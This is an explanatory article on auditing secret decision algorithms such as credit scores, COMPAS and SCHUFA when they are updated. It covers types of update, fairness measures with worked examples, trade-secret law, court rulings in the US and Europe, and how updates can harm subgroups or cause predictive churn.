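# Auditing Proprietary Decision Algorithms When They Are Updated

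## What a proprietary decision system is and what counts as an update

A proprietary decision algorithm is software that one company builds and keeps secret, and that other organisations pay to use in decisions about people, such as whether to lend to them, interview them, give them extra medical attention or release them before trial. The software typically produces a score or ranking, which a staff member or a fixed rule turns into a decision.

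In an audit, someone other than the maker of a proprietary decision system tests it against a stated standard. The auditor examines the version in use at the time, but the company may later replace it without telling her. Her findings apply to the new version only if the change did not affect what she measured, and she may be unable to check that.

### The parties, and a running example

Suppose a lender buys a default-risk score from a scoring company, the provider. The provider has trained a model on past loans by adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs matched who had repaid and who had not. The lender sends in each new applicant's data and gets back a score, the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay. It rejects everyone who scores above a cut-off of 50%. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make or support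 decisions, and the applicant is the person decided about. The auditor might be a regulator, a consultancy paid by the lender, an academic or a journalist. There is usually also a data supplier, here a credit bureau that reports each applicant's payment history.

No one sees the whole system. The provider knows the model and its past versions, but may not know the lender's cut-off or what happened to the applicants. The lender knows its cut-off, whom it turned down and which of its borrowers stopped paying, but not how the score is calculated. The applicant knows her own circumstances and the decision she received. The auditor knows what the others let her see. The most limited form of access is black-box access, which only lets her send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets her inspect and run the code and parameters.

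### Secrecy and complexity

The law professor Frank Pasquale made "black box" the usual phrase for such systems with his book *The Black Box Society* (2015), about secret algorithms in search, finance and reputation scoring. He used it to mean both a recording device that monitors people and a system whose workings nobody outside can see. The term is older than his book; the philosopher Mario Bunge was writing about a theory of black boxes in 1963.

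A system can be a black box in the second sense for two unrelated reasons. Its function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Pedreschi (2018) makes the same distinction in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, where he describes the model as "either not comprehensible to stakeholders, or secret" and includes credit-risk scores among his examples.

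Secrecy and complexity each make a score hard to explain, and removing one leaves the other in place. Suppose a provider computes a score from 2,000 small decision trees and publishes everything about it. Anyone can then run the model, but nobody can read 2,000 trees and explain why a particular applicant scored 62%. If the provider instead replaces the trees with three short rules and keeps them secret, the applicant still cannot find out the reason for the score.

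Rudin's main example suggests that a decision system can stay secret even when its task does not require a complex model. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool, in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts this equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and she notes that if people mistype 1% of the questionnaire entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. She sees no obvious way to make money from the three-rule model, which would help to explain why courts still buy COMPAS. She also claims more generally that complicated models seldom beat simple ones by much on structured data with meaningful features, such as ages, balances and counts of missed payments. Most credit scoring uses data of this kind,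 though she grants that image recognition is different.

Deployers of a proprietary system can know as little about how it works as outsiders do. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor it in themselves, and she thinks many may not know that they need to.

Outsiders can try to work out what a secret model does by fitting a simpler model to its outputs, but the simpler model can reproduce those outputs and still misdescribe how the secret model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model that used race to COMPAS's outputs, and its reporters concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal record. Her objection does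 not settle whether COMPAS treats black and white defendants alike. A simpler model also describes only one version of the secret model, so somebody has to build it again after the provider retrains.

When an auditor only needs to notice an update, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than complexity. If the provider hands over the old and new versions of the 2,000 trees, she can run the same thousand applicants through both and count the decisions that change, without understanding either version. With three secret rules, she can make that comparison only if she recorded the old answers before the update or the provider still lets her query the old version. Trade-secret law, which protects information that is valuable because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, therefore matters a good deal.

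### What counts as an update

An update is any change that can alter the system's outputs. Several of the changes below involve no new release.

| Update | What it might be at the lender | Who controls it | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New code | The provider corrects the way the software adds up an applicant's debts | Provider | Provider; the lender if the provider mentions it |
| Retraining | The provider refits the model to last year's loans, so the parameters change | Provider | Provider; the lender if it resubmits an old application and compares scores |
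| Recalibration | The provider rescales the scores so that "30%" again means 30 defaults in 100, usually leaving the order of applicants as it was | Provider, or the lender if it does its own rescaling | Whoever does the rescaling |
| Moved cut-off | The lender starts rejecting above 25% instead of 50% | Lender, unless it simply accepts the provider's default | Lender |
| Changed data feed | The credit bureau begins to count missed rent payments | Bureau | Bureau; perhaps neither the lender nor the provider |
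| Changed serving settings | The machines that run the model start treating a missing income as zero instead of as the average | Provider, or the company that hosts the model | Provider or host |

Some systems also keep learning from new data while in use, which amounts to retraining in many small steps without release dates.

Providers often give each version of a model an identifying name or number. This identifier helps with the first two rows of the table. But it may stay the same when the lender moves its cut-off or the bureau alters its feed, and the provider decides whether to change it when the serving settings change. So the system can treat two applicants differently under the same identifier.

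A decision system's results can also change without an update, because the incoming data has drifted. In a recession, for example, different people apply for loans, and the lender may reject more of them even though no part of its system has changed. An auditor who sees only the monthly rejection rate cannot tell drift from an update.

### Same model, different rejections

The moved cut-off is the easiest update to overlook, because nothing about the model changes. A small invented example shows how much it can do. Take 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and a model that gives only three different scores. Suppose too that the lender somehow knows what every applicant would do with a loan. (A real lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, which makes real audits harder than this one.)

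| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would default | Group B: applicants | Group B: would default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 40 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 100 | 36 |

With the cut-off at 50%, the lender rejects the 60 people who score 60%, of whom 20 are from group A and 40 from group B. If it lowers the cut-off to 25%, it also rejects everyone who scores 30%, which raises the total to 110. Of the 50 additional people rejected, 35 would have repaid their loans. An auditor who reran her tests on the model alone would get exactly the same scores as before.

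Auditors commonly use several measures to determine whether this treats the groups differently. Because the model predicts defaults, a "positive" is a person who would default, and the lender "flags" a person by rejecting her.

- The true-positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model flags. At the 50% cut-off the lender rejects 12 of the 24 defaulters in group A, so the rate is 50%. In group B it is 24 of 36, or 67%.
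- The false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives, here the people who would repay, that the model wrongly flags. That is 8 of 76 in group A (11%) and 16 of 64 in group B (25%).
- A subgroup gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. The gap in the false-positive rate is 14 percentage points.
- Statistical parity holds when the lender rejects the same share of each group, whatever they would have done with the money. It fails here, 20% against 40%.
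- Calibration holds when the scores are right as probabilities: of the people who score 30%, 30% default. It holds exactly, for both groups, in every row of the table.

The score is calibrated and the error rates still differ between the groups. More people in group B would default, so more of group B sits in the high-scoring row, including people who would in fact repay. Here is what the lower cut-off does to the gaps:

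| Measure | Cut-off 50%: A | Cut-off 50%: B | Gap (points) | Cut-off 25%: A | Cut-off 25%: B | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share rejected | 20% | 40% | 20 | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| True-positive rate | 50% | 67% | 17 | 75% | 92% | 17 |
| False-positive rate | 11% | 25% | 14 | 29% | 58% | 29 |

The gap in the false-positive rate doubles, and the lender now turns away more than half of the people in group B who would have repaid. The gap in the true-positive rate does not change, though with other numbers it would. Calibration does not change either, because it depends only on the scores, which are the same. An auditor who had chosen either of those two measures would correctly report no change. So an audit result means little unless the auditor names both the measure and the cut-off.

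### "Consequential decision" and the law in Colorado

Lending, hiring and medical care come up together in this field partly because US state law groups them under one term, "consequential decision". The best-known definition is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which covers decisions with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The list omits bail, parole and sentencing, but in wider use the term covers any decision with a large effect on a person's life, including these decisions about liberty.

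The 2024 act never took effect. Its text set a start date of 1 February 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the date was later pushed back to 30 June and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. According to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a replacement bill was introduced on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date on 20 November. The new act keeps the term "consequential decision" and drops legal services from the list.

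Under the 2024 act, a deployer would have had to assess the system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Changes that a system made by continuing to learn would not have counted if the deployer had determined them in advance in its first assessment and the technical documentation covered them. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the 2026 act that replaced it leaves out impact assessments, mandatory risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care.

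The remaining duty is mostly to give notice. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a "developer" (the provider) to tell each deployer about any "material update" within a reasonable time, and to keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. A material update is a new version, patch or revision, including changes to model parameters or default settings, that the developer knows or should know is likely to affect the outputs materially. New code, retraining and recalibration by the provider count if their effect is large enough, and the provider judges this first. A cut-off that the lender moves on its own does not count, because the developer owes the duty to the deployer. On a natural reading, a change that the credit bureau makes to its own data does not count either.

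The lender must also tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what part the system played and how to ask for more information, including the version number "if applicable". The lender has to pass on only what the provider has given it, and it may withhold trade secrets if it says so. The applicant cannot sue under the act, which only the state's Attorney General can enforce. His revised draft rules of 6 October 2026 keep the January date and include an assurance that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement binds no one, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

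California's rules take effect on the same day and use the term "significant decisions" instead. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only where the software substantially replaces human judgement. They do not cover the system if a loan officer understands the score, weighs it against the rest of the file and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado's act still covers the system in that case, as long as the score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

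## How secrecy is protected and where courts have limited it

Colorado lets lenders withhold trade secrets from rejected applicants. Providers elsewhere rely on similar protection, as well as on contracts and objections in court. When people have asked judges to make a provider explain a score, the outcome has depended a lot on the country and on how much the score counted in the decision.

### How a provider keeps a system closed

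A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, whereas a patent requires the inventor to publish how the invention works and expires after about twenty years. Trade-secret law also suits a product that changes often, because it covers each retrained version from the first day. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's trade secrets directive, both from 2016, define a trade secret in much the same way, and the weights in a default-risk score will usually qualify.

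Trade secret law forbids people to obtain a secret through theft, bribery or breach of a duty, but it allows them to work the secret out from a product they lawfully have. Under the US act, reverse engineering is not "improper means". The EU directive lets a product's lawful holder observe, study, disassemble or test it, unless the holder has a valid legal duty not to. Providers use contracts to create that duty.

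Even if the lender has the provider's technical manual and a report on how often the score is wrong, a confidentiality clause in its contract can stop it from giving either to an auditor. The provider has a legal reason to insist on the clause as well as a commercial one. The law requires the owner of a trade secret to take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a company that lets its customers talk freely may no longer meet that requirement.

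Public agencies sign such contracts too, even though they are subject to public-records laws. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) tested how much those laws help by filing 42 requests in 23 US states about six prediction programs used by state and local governments. Almost none of the replies let them judge how a program worked or whether it was fair. Some agencies made overly broad trade-secret claims, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that a bigger obstacle was that agencies often had never written the relevant records or asked the contractor for them. In those cases, removing the confidentiality clause would have achieved little.

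An outsider might bypass the deployer and test the system herself, if it has a public front end such as a job site or an online loan form. The terms of use often forbid this. They may rule out fake accounts, automated queries and reverse engineering, and some software licences also forbid customers to publish test results. (Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose benchmarks in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow.)

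For years, US researchers also had to worry that breaking such terms was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A group of academics sued to find out whether they could legally test job sites for discrimination by posing as job-seekers and employers. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms of use is not in itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly a year later, in Van Buren v. United States, but left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised. Neither ruling stops a provider from closing a tester's account or suing the tester for breach of contract. Testing with invented applicants is riskier in lending than in hiring, because lying to a bank to influence a loan decision is a separate federal crime.

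Providers have a technical reason to restrict queries as well. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct a model from its answers. The simplest case is logistic regression, a standard method for credit scores. If *p* is the predicted probability of default and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the inputs, the model is

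ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The secret consists of the *n* weights and the constant *b*. Anyone who knows the inputs and sees the exact probability gets one linear equation per query, so *n* + 1 suitably varied queries are enough to solve for all of them (thirteen queries for twelve inputs). Rounded outputs and more complicated models raise the number, sometimes enormously, but a provider that sold a simple model through an open interface could not count on keeping it secret for long. Many credit scores, however, have no open interface, and only organisations that have signed the contract can query them.

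If a dispute reaches court, the provider can object to disclosure. In civil cases, US judges often respond with a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts see the secret but forbids them to share it or use it outside the case. Courts have sometimes given criminal defendants less access. In People v. Chubbs (2015), a murder case that relied on a DNA match, the trial judge ordered the maker of the matching software to disclose its source code. A California appeal court overturned the order, accepting that the code was privileged as a trade secret and finding that the defendant had not shown that he needed it.

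### What Eric Loomis could and could not see

The best-known US ruling on a secret risk score concerns COMPAS, the tool that Rudin compared with three simple rules. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with taking part in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The corrections department's sentencing report included his COMPAS results, which rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge cited these results among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

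Loomis saw his scores and the questionnaire answers and criminal record used to calculate them. Neither he nor the judge saw how COMPAS weighs the answers or turns them into a score, because the provider, then called Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check whether the score was accurate.

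In State v. Loomis (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. He could check his answers and his record, it reasoned, and dispute the score if they were wrong, and he had seen everything that the judge had seen. It also accepted the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases it set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and has to give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also carry these warnings:

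- The provider has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet finished checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and "re-norming" because populations change.
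- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the corrections department with matters such as treatment and supervision, and not for sentencing.

The court later acknowledged that some of these might go out of date. Re-norming is an update because it recalculates which raw scores count as low, medium or high risk, so the same answers can afterwards put a defendant in a different category. The court wanted re-norming to happen regularly but did not require anyone to tell a defendant when it had last happened or which version produced his score.

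The Wisconsin court's argument that defendants can check the inputs is also weaker than it looks. After New York denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record, he found that an officer had answered one of his COMPAS questions wrongly. But because the weights were secret, he could not prove how much the error had mattered.

The secrecy also made it hard for the judges to understand COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the majority refused it. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) objected that the warnings encourage scepticism but give judges no idea how sceptical to be.

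### Wexler's argument against a privilege

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor who brought Rodríguez's case to wider attention, made the fullest argument against this kind of secrecy in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She thinks trade secrets should have no privilege in criminal cases. A legal privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence, as a lawyer can withhold what a client said.

She argues that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a secret and profiting from it, and that a defendant who wants to challenge a risk score or a DNA match is not a competitor. The privilege also lacks the justification behind other privileges, such as lawyer–client privilege, which exists because clients would otherwise not speak openly to their lawyers. A software company and the state that buys its product have no comparable relationship.

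Wexler then argues that providers do not need the trade secret privilege. Judges can already reject requests for irrelevant material and attach a protective order to anything they order a company to produce. Even direct competitors regularly sue each other under such orders. The privilege adds a hurdle for defendants, who must show that they need the information before they have seen it, and Chubbs failed to show this. Wexler also finds little historical basis for applying the privilege in criminal cases.

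People who see confidential material may leak it. For example, an expert for the defence may later work for a rival company, and she cannot forget what she has read. Courts accept this risk in civil cases for the sake of much smaller interests than a person's liberty. Repeated requests might also cost a small company so much that it stops selling to courts, though that might be the right result if it cannot defend its product.

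The drawback of protective orders that matters more for audits is that an expert who finds a fault under one usually cannot tell the next defendant about it. Every defendant may have to start again, possibly with a different version of the system. Wexler's proposal would let more people examine these systems, but it would not give anyone a continuous record of them. It also covers only criminal cases, so a rejected borrower or a dismissed employee needs some other legal basis for access.

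### The Houston teachers

Public employees in the United States can sometimes rely on due process, as Loomis tried to. Houston's school district decided which teachers to dismiss using ratings from EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has added to pupils' test results. SAS kept the equations and source code secret from both the district and the teachers, whose union sued.

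In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, rejected most of the union's claims but let its procedural due process claim go to trial. He wrote that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and that without access to SAS's proprietary information the scores would remain a "black box," "impervious to challenge". He thought the right remedy when a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm incompatible with due process was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", and he did not order SAS to disclose that information.

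This answers the provider's objection because SAS keeps its secret, though it loses the customer or at least that use of the product. The outcome probably differed from Loomis because the score carried more weight in Houston, where the district could dismiss a teacher largely because of it. The Wisconsin judge had other grounds for the sentence.

Smith's opinion also describes a problem with correcting errors. EVAAS estimates teachers' scores together, and the district told its staff that it could not correct one teacher's data without rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay for the rerun, which might change every other teacher's score. Correcting one score was therefore an update that could affect thousands of people, and the district had reason not to do it.

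The district settled in October 2017, before a final judgment, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores while nobody could verify them independently. The ruling also came from only one trial judge and concerned a public employer, which is bound by due process, unlike a private bank.

### A ten-euro phone contract in Austria

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds private companies and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For several years it was unclear how much information this right required and whether trade secrecy could override it.

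The EU Court of Justice ruled on both the protection of secrecy and its limits in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment, and the litigation lasted years. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

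For example, the provider might tell her, "With one missed payment instead of two, your score would have been 40%." To say this honestly, the provider has to rerun the version that scored her with that one input changed. The court did not discuss updates, but a provider that had overwritten the old version could only guess what the score would have been.

The court rejected an Austrian rule that in principle denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. A provider that thinks a detail is secret has to give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This lets someone outside the company examine the secrecy claim, whereas in Loomis nobody in the courtroom had seen what the company was protecting.

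The right applies only when a decision is based solely on automated processing and affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. A credit bureau can therefore reply that the bank makes the decision. The court had partly limited this defense in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, by ruling that producing a score counts as the decision if the bank relies heavily on that score. Rejected customers still had to show how the bank had used the score.

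### SCHUFA wins four appeals and loses an argument

Until then, SCHUFA could keep secret its formula, its weights and the groups with which it compares people, because the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had protected them in 2014. According to Blasek (2025), people who ask receive a lot of general information, the rough method (for example "logistic regression") and their scores, but are not told which facts about them went into the calculation or how much weight each had.

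Four people who had received such letters in 2023 took SCHUFA to court. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter one of them received. It had a table of all the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. In replies to the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. The letter did not explain why, and he could not have told from the table whether his own data had changed, the bank had requested different kinds of score, or SCHUFA had altered the model.

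In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the most influential criteria, though not the algorithm itself. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden court's four judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. The Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimants. The Federal Court disagreed and held that the right to an explanation exists only if a third party relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract.

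The court's written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. When a score determined the decision, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. Pfitzer notes that it must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. It still does not have to disclose the formula. If a particular detail really is secret, a court or the data-protection authority must weigh the competing interests, as in Dun & Bradstreet.

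The Federal Court also made it much easier to prove that a score mattered. The claimant must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around that time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA must cast doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had required more proof. Banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the judges did not think this weakened the presumption, since one cannot tell from the duty how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

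The Dresden court must still decide whether SCHUFA calculates its "base score" only for the consumer's own information and sends it to nobody, as SCHUFA says. If so, the claimants have no right to an explanation of that score. They must rewrite two requests that the Federal Court found too vague, one for the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and one for the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is to a bank. The Federal Court added that the GDPR does not entitle people to information about *Aussagekraft* in any case.

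Section 37a of the German Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026, a month after the judgments. Under the text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), whoever produces a score must now tell the person, on request, which of her data and which criteria it used, how it weighted the most influential ones, what the *Aussagekraft* (informative value) of the score is, and who received it. The statute uses both phrases that the judges had found too vague for a court order, so claimants will probably have to argue again about what they mean.

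In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), Germany's data-protection authorities take the position that the new section applies directly only to automated decisions. On this reading, it does not directly cover a bank whose staff really make their own decisions. The authorities still want scoring companies to take account of the section's list of forbidden data in such cases.

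### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

Providers commonly give three reasons for secrecy: they need to recover their investment, applicants would game a score they understood, and disclosure could expose other people's data.

The investment argument is strong against publishing everything. A company may spend years collecting loan histories and building a model of 2,000 trees, and a rival could use the model for free the day after it was posted online. But hardly any of the people in these cases asked for full publication. A rival learns little from being told that one applicant's missed payments raised her score by 20 points, and an expert under a protective order may not pass on what she sees. FICO, whose scores most US lenders use, still sells them despite having long published the approximate weight of each category: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of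 credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. The argument also depends on the secret being worth protecting. If three rules predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does, secrecy may partly protect customers' belief that COMPAS is better than it is.

Whether people can game an algorithm depends on which inputs they can change, and whether gaming does harm depends on whether those changes also alter the risk. A defendant cannot change his age or remove a past conviction. A borrower who learns that missed payments count heavily, and so pays on time, becomes a better risk, which is what the lender wants. Gaming is a problem when people can improve an input without becoming safer. For example, US credit scores counted cards on which a person was only an authorised user, and companies began selling places on strangers' accounts with good payment histories. FICO announced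 in 2007 that its next version would ignore such cards, but then dropped that plan and tried to detect the purchased ones instead. The risk of such gaming is a fair reason to keep some details secret, above all in fraud detection. It does not justify hiding broad weights, or hiding anything from regulators, who have no reason to game the score.

Privacy is a good reason to protect the training data, which may include millions of people's payment records, but it is usually a poor reason to withhold a model's weights. A model can leak information about the people in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2017) showed that someone with only black-box access can sometimes tell whether a particular person's record was used. Models that have memorised their training data are most at risk. But a dozen weights fitted to millions of loans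 reveal almost nothing about any one borrower, and an explanation of an applicant's score mainly concerns her own data.

None of the three reasons requires a provider to hide that it has made an update. A rival would gain almost nothing from a date and a version number.

### No right to see the next version

The European rulings give a person an explanation of a score that already exists and has harmed them. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the new presumption but objects that the German judges have ruled out any check in advance. Someone who just wants to know what the machine calculates has no right to find out, and in her view the court has turned a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. She is right about the timing. Some outsiders do see more, since by Blasek's account SCHUFA discloses its method to external experts and the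 supervisory authority, but that does not help an independent auditor who has not suffered a loss.

A correct explanation can also go out of date before the person can use it. Suppose the score used by the lender in the running example depends on missed payments and recent applications for credit. The applicant has two of each, and the cut-off is still 50%.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
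| Score in % | 10 + 20 × missed payments + 5 × applications | 10 + 10 × missed payments + 20 × applications |
| When she first applies (2 missed, 2 applications) | 60: rejected | 70: rejected |
| A year later (1 missed, 2 applications) | 40: accepted | 60: rejected |

Version 1 rejects her, and the provider truthfully explains that one fewer missed payment would have brought her score down to 40%. She waits until an old missed payment drops off her record and applies again. By then the provider has switched to version 2, and she gets 60% again. She can now ask for a second explanation, but nobody had to tell her that the first one no longer applied.

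The SCHUFA litigation is about letters from 2023, but since the spring of 2026 the company has been moving to a new score with twelve criteria. In a question printed with the government's reply of 19 May (Bundestag, 2026), members of parliament complained that people would still depend on ratings that are hard to follow. The new statute may force further changes, because it bars scores within its scope from using age, sex or address data. The judgments list date of birth, gender and the number of a person's addresses among the data that SCHUFA had grouped for scoring. So even if the four claimants eventually win in Dresden, they will get an account of a model that SCHUFA is phasing out.

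Section 37a requires the scoring company to keep the information it needs for its explanations for only one year, while Colorado's act requires developers to keep their changelogs for three. A person who asks late, or an auditor who wants to compare this year's weights with those of two years ago, may find that the company has lawfully deleted the records.

Public bodies have sometimes released old versions of their algorithms. France's family-benefits fund uses a score to choose which recipients to investigate for overpayments. In 2023 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published the source code of two versions used between 2010 and 2018. The fund had handed those over but withheld the version then in use, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid checks. The old code showed that a low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood each raised a person's score,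 though few people could have changed these things to avoid a check. The group could not confirm from the old code how the fund was scoring people in 2023.

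## What can go wrong when a model is updated

How an old version of a model behaves is a poor guide to how a new one will behave. This is true even when the provider has tested the new version and found it more accurate, because an update can raise overall accuracy and still do harm. A system can also get worse because nobody updates it.

### A better average and a worse-off group

Suppose a provider retrains a model and tests both versions on the same 10,000 people.

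| | People | Errors before | Errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority group | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 720 (8%) |
| Minority group | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 220 (22%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,050 (10.5%) | 940 (9.4%) |

A provider can truthfully report that an update cut total errors by a tenth, even though it made members of the minority almost 50% more likely to get a wrong result. Training usually minimises total error, so an update that makes 180 fewer mistakes in the majority and 70 more in the minority counts as an improvement. This can happen when the new training data come mostly from the majority, or when a new input is informative for only one group. An auditor can't detect the problem from overall accuracy, and has to run both versions on the same people, count the errors by group, and use a statistical test to rule out chance. A series of updates can do the same damage slowly if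 each one harms the minority too little for a reviewer to object.

An update may disadvantage a group that an auditor would not think to check. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated a common kind of hospital update using the records of 78,475 emergency visits. The original model used information such as age, vital signs and triage category to predict, three hours after a patient arrived, whether the hospital would admit them. One update only retrained the model on the same kinds of input, while the other also added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by that time. Each version flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores.

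With the laboratory results added, the list included 38.4% of all the patients whom the hospital later admitted, compared with 35.9% after plain retraining. But among admitted patients who had no results yet, it included 4.2% instead of 18.8%, or about 38 people instead of 167 in each test. For each of these patients who dropped off the list, about three admitted patients with results joined it.

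Doctors tend to order tests for people who look ill, so the model learned that patients without results are probably at lower risk. This is true on average, and the predicted risks for these patients became more accurate. The hospital admitted 23% of them, while plain retraining predicted 34% and the update with laboratory results predicted 27%. A calibration check would therefore have favoured the update with laboratory results, even though it pushed these patients off the list and had no new information for identifying the seriously ill among them.

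Siddappa and colleagues found nearly the same thing at a second hospital, where the share caught fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. It happened with both linear and tree-based models. In every racial group at the first hospital, patients without results did worse and patients with results did better, so an auditor who compared only racial groups could easily have missed the problem. A simple remedy was to give patients without results the same share of the list as they had after plain retraining. The list then caught 18.7% of the patients without results who needed admission, and 38.1% of all admitted patients. Black patients without results still did somewhat worse than under plain retraining at the first hospital (11.7% against 14.2%).

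No hospital had deployed this update. But a lender would create the same kind of group if it added data that only some applicants can supply, such as bank-account data.

### Different decisions from an equally accurate model

An update can also change thousands of decisions and leave accuracy exactly where it was. Suppose the old and new versions each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree. If they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree about 20% of people, namely the 10% whom the old version gets wrong and the 10% whom the new one gets wrong. In general, if the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and both versions are wrong about a share *b* of people,

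disagreement = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer.

Researchers call this disagreement predictive churn. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, where churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1% the update only corrects mistakes, while at 19% it corrects 10% of all decisions and makes mistakes on another 9% that were previously right. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) focuses on these new mistakes, which it calls negative flips, and warns that a new version cannot learn much from new data if its maker forces it to match the old one too closely. Zero churn is a bad target because every corrected mistake changes a decision.

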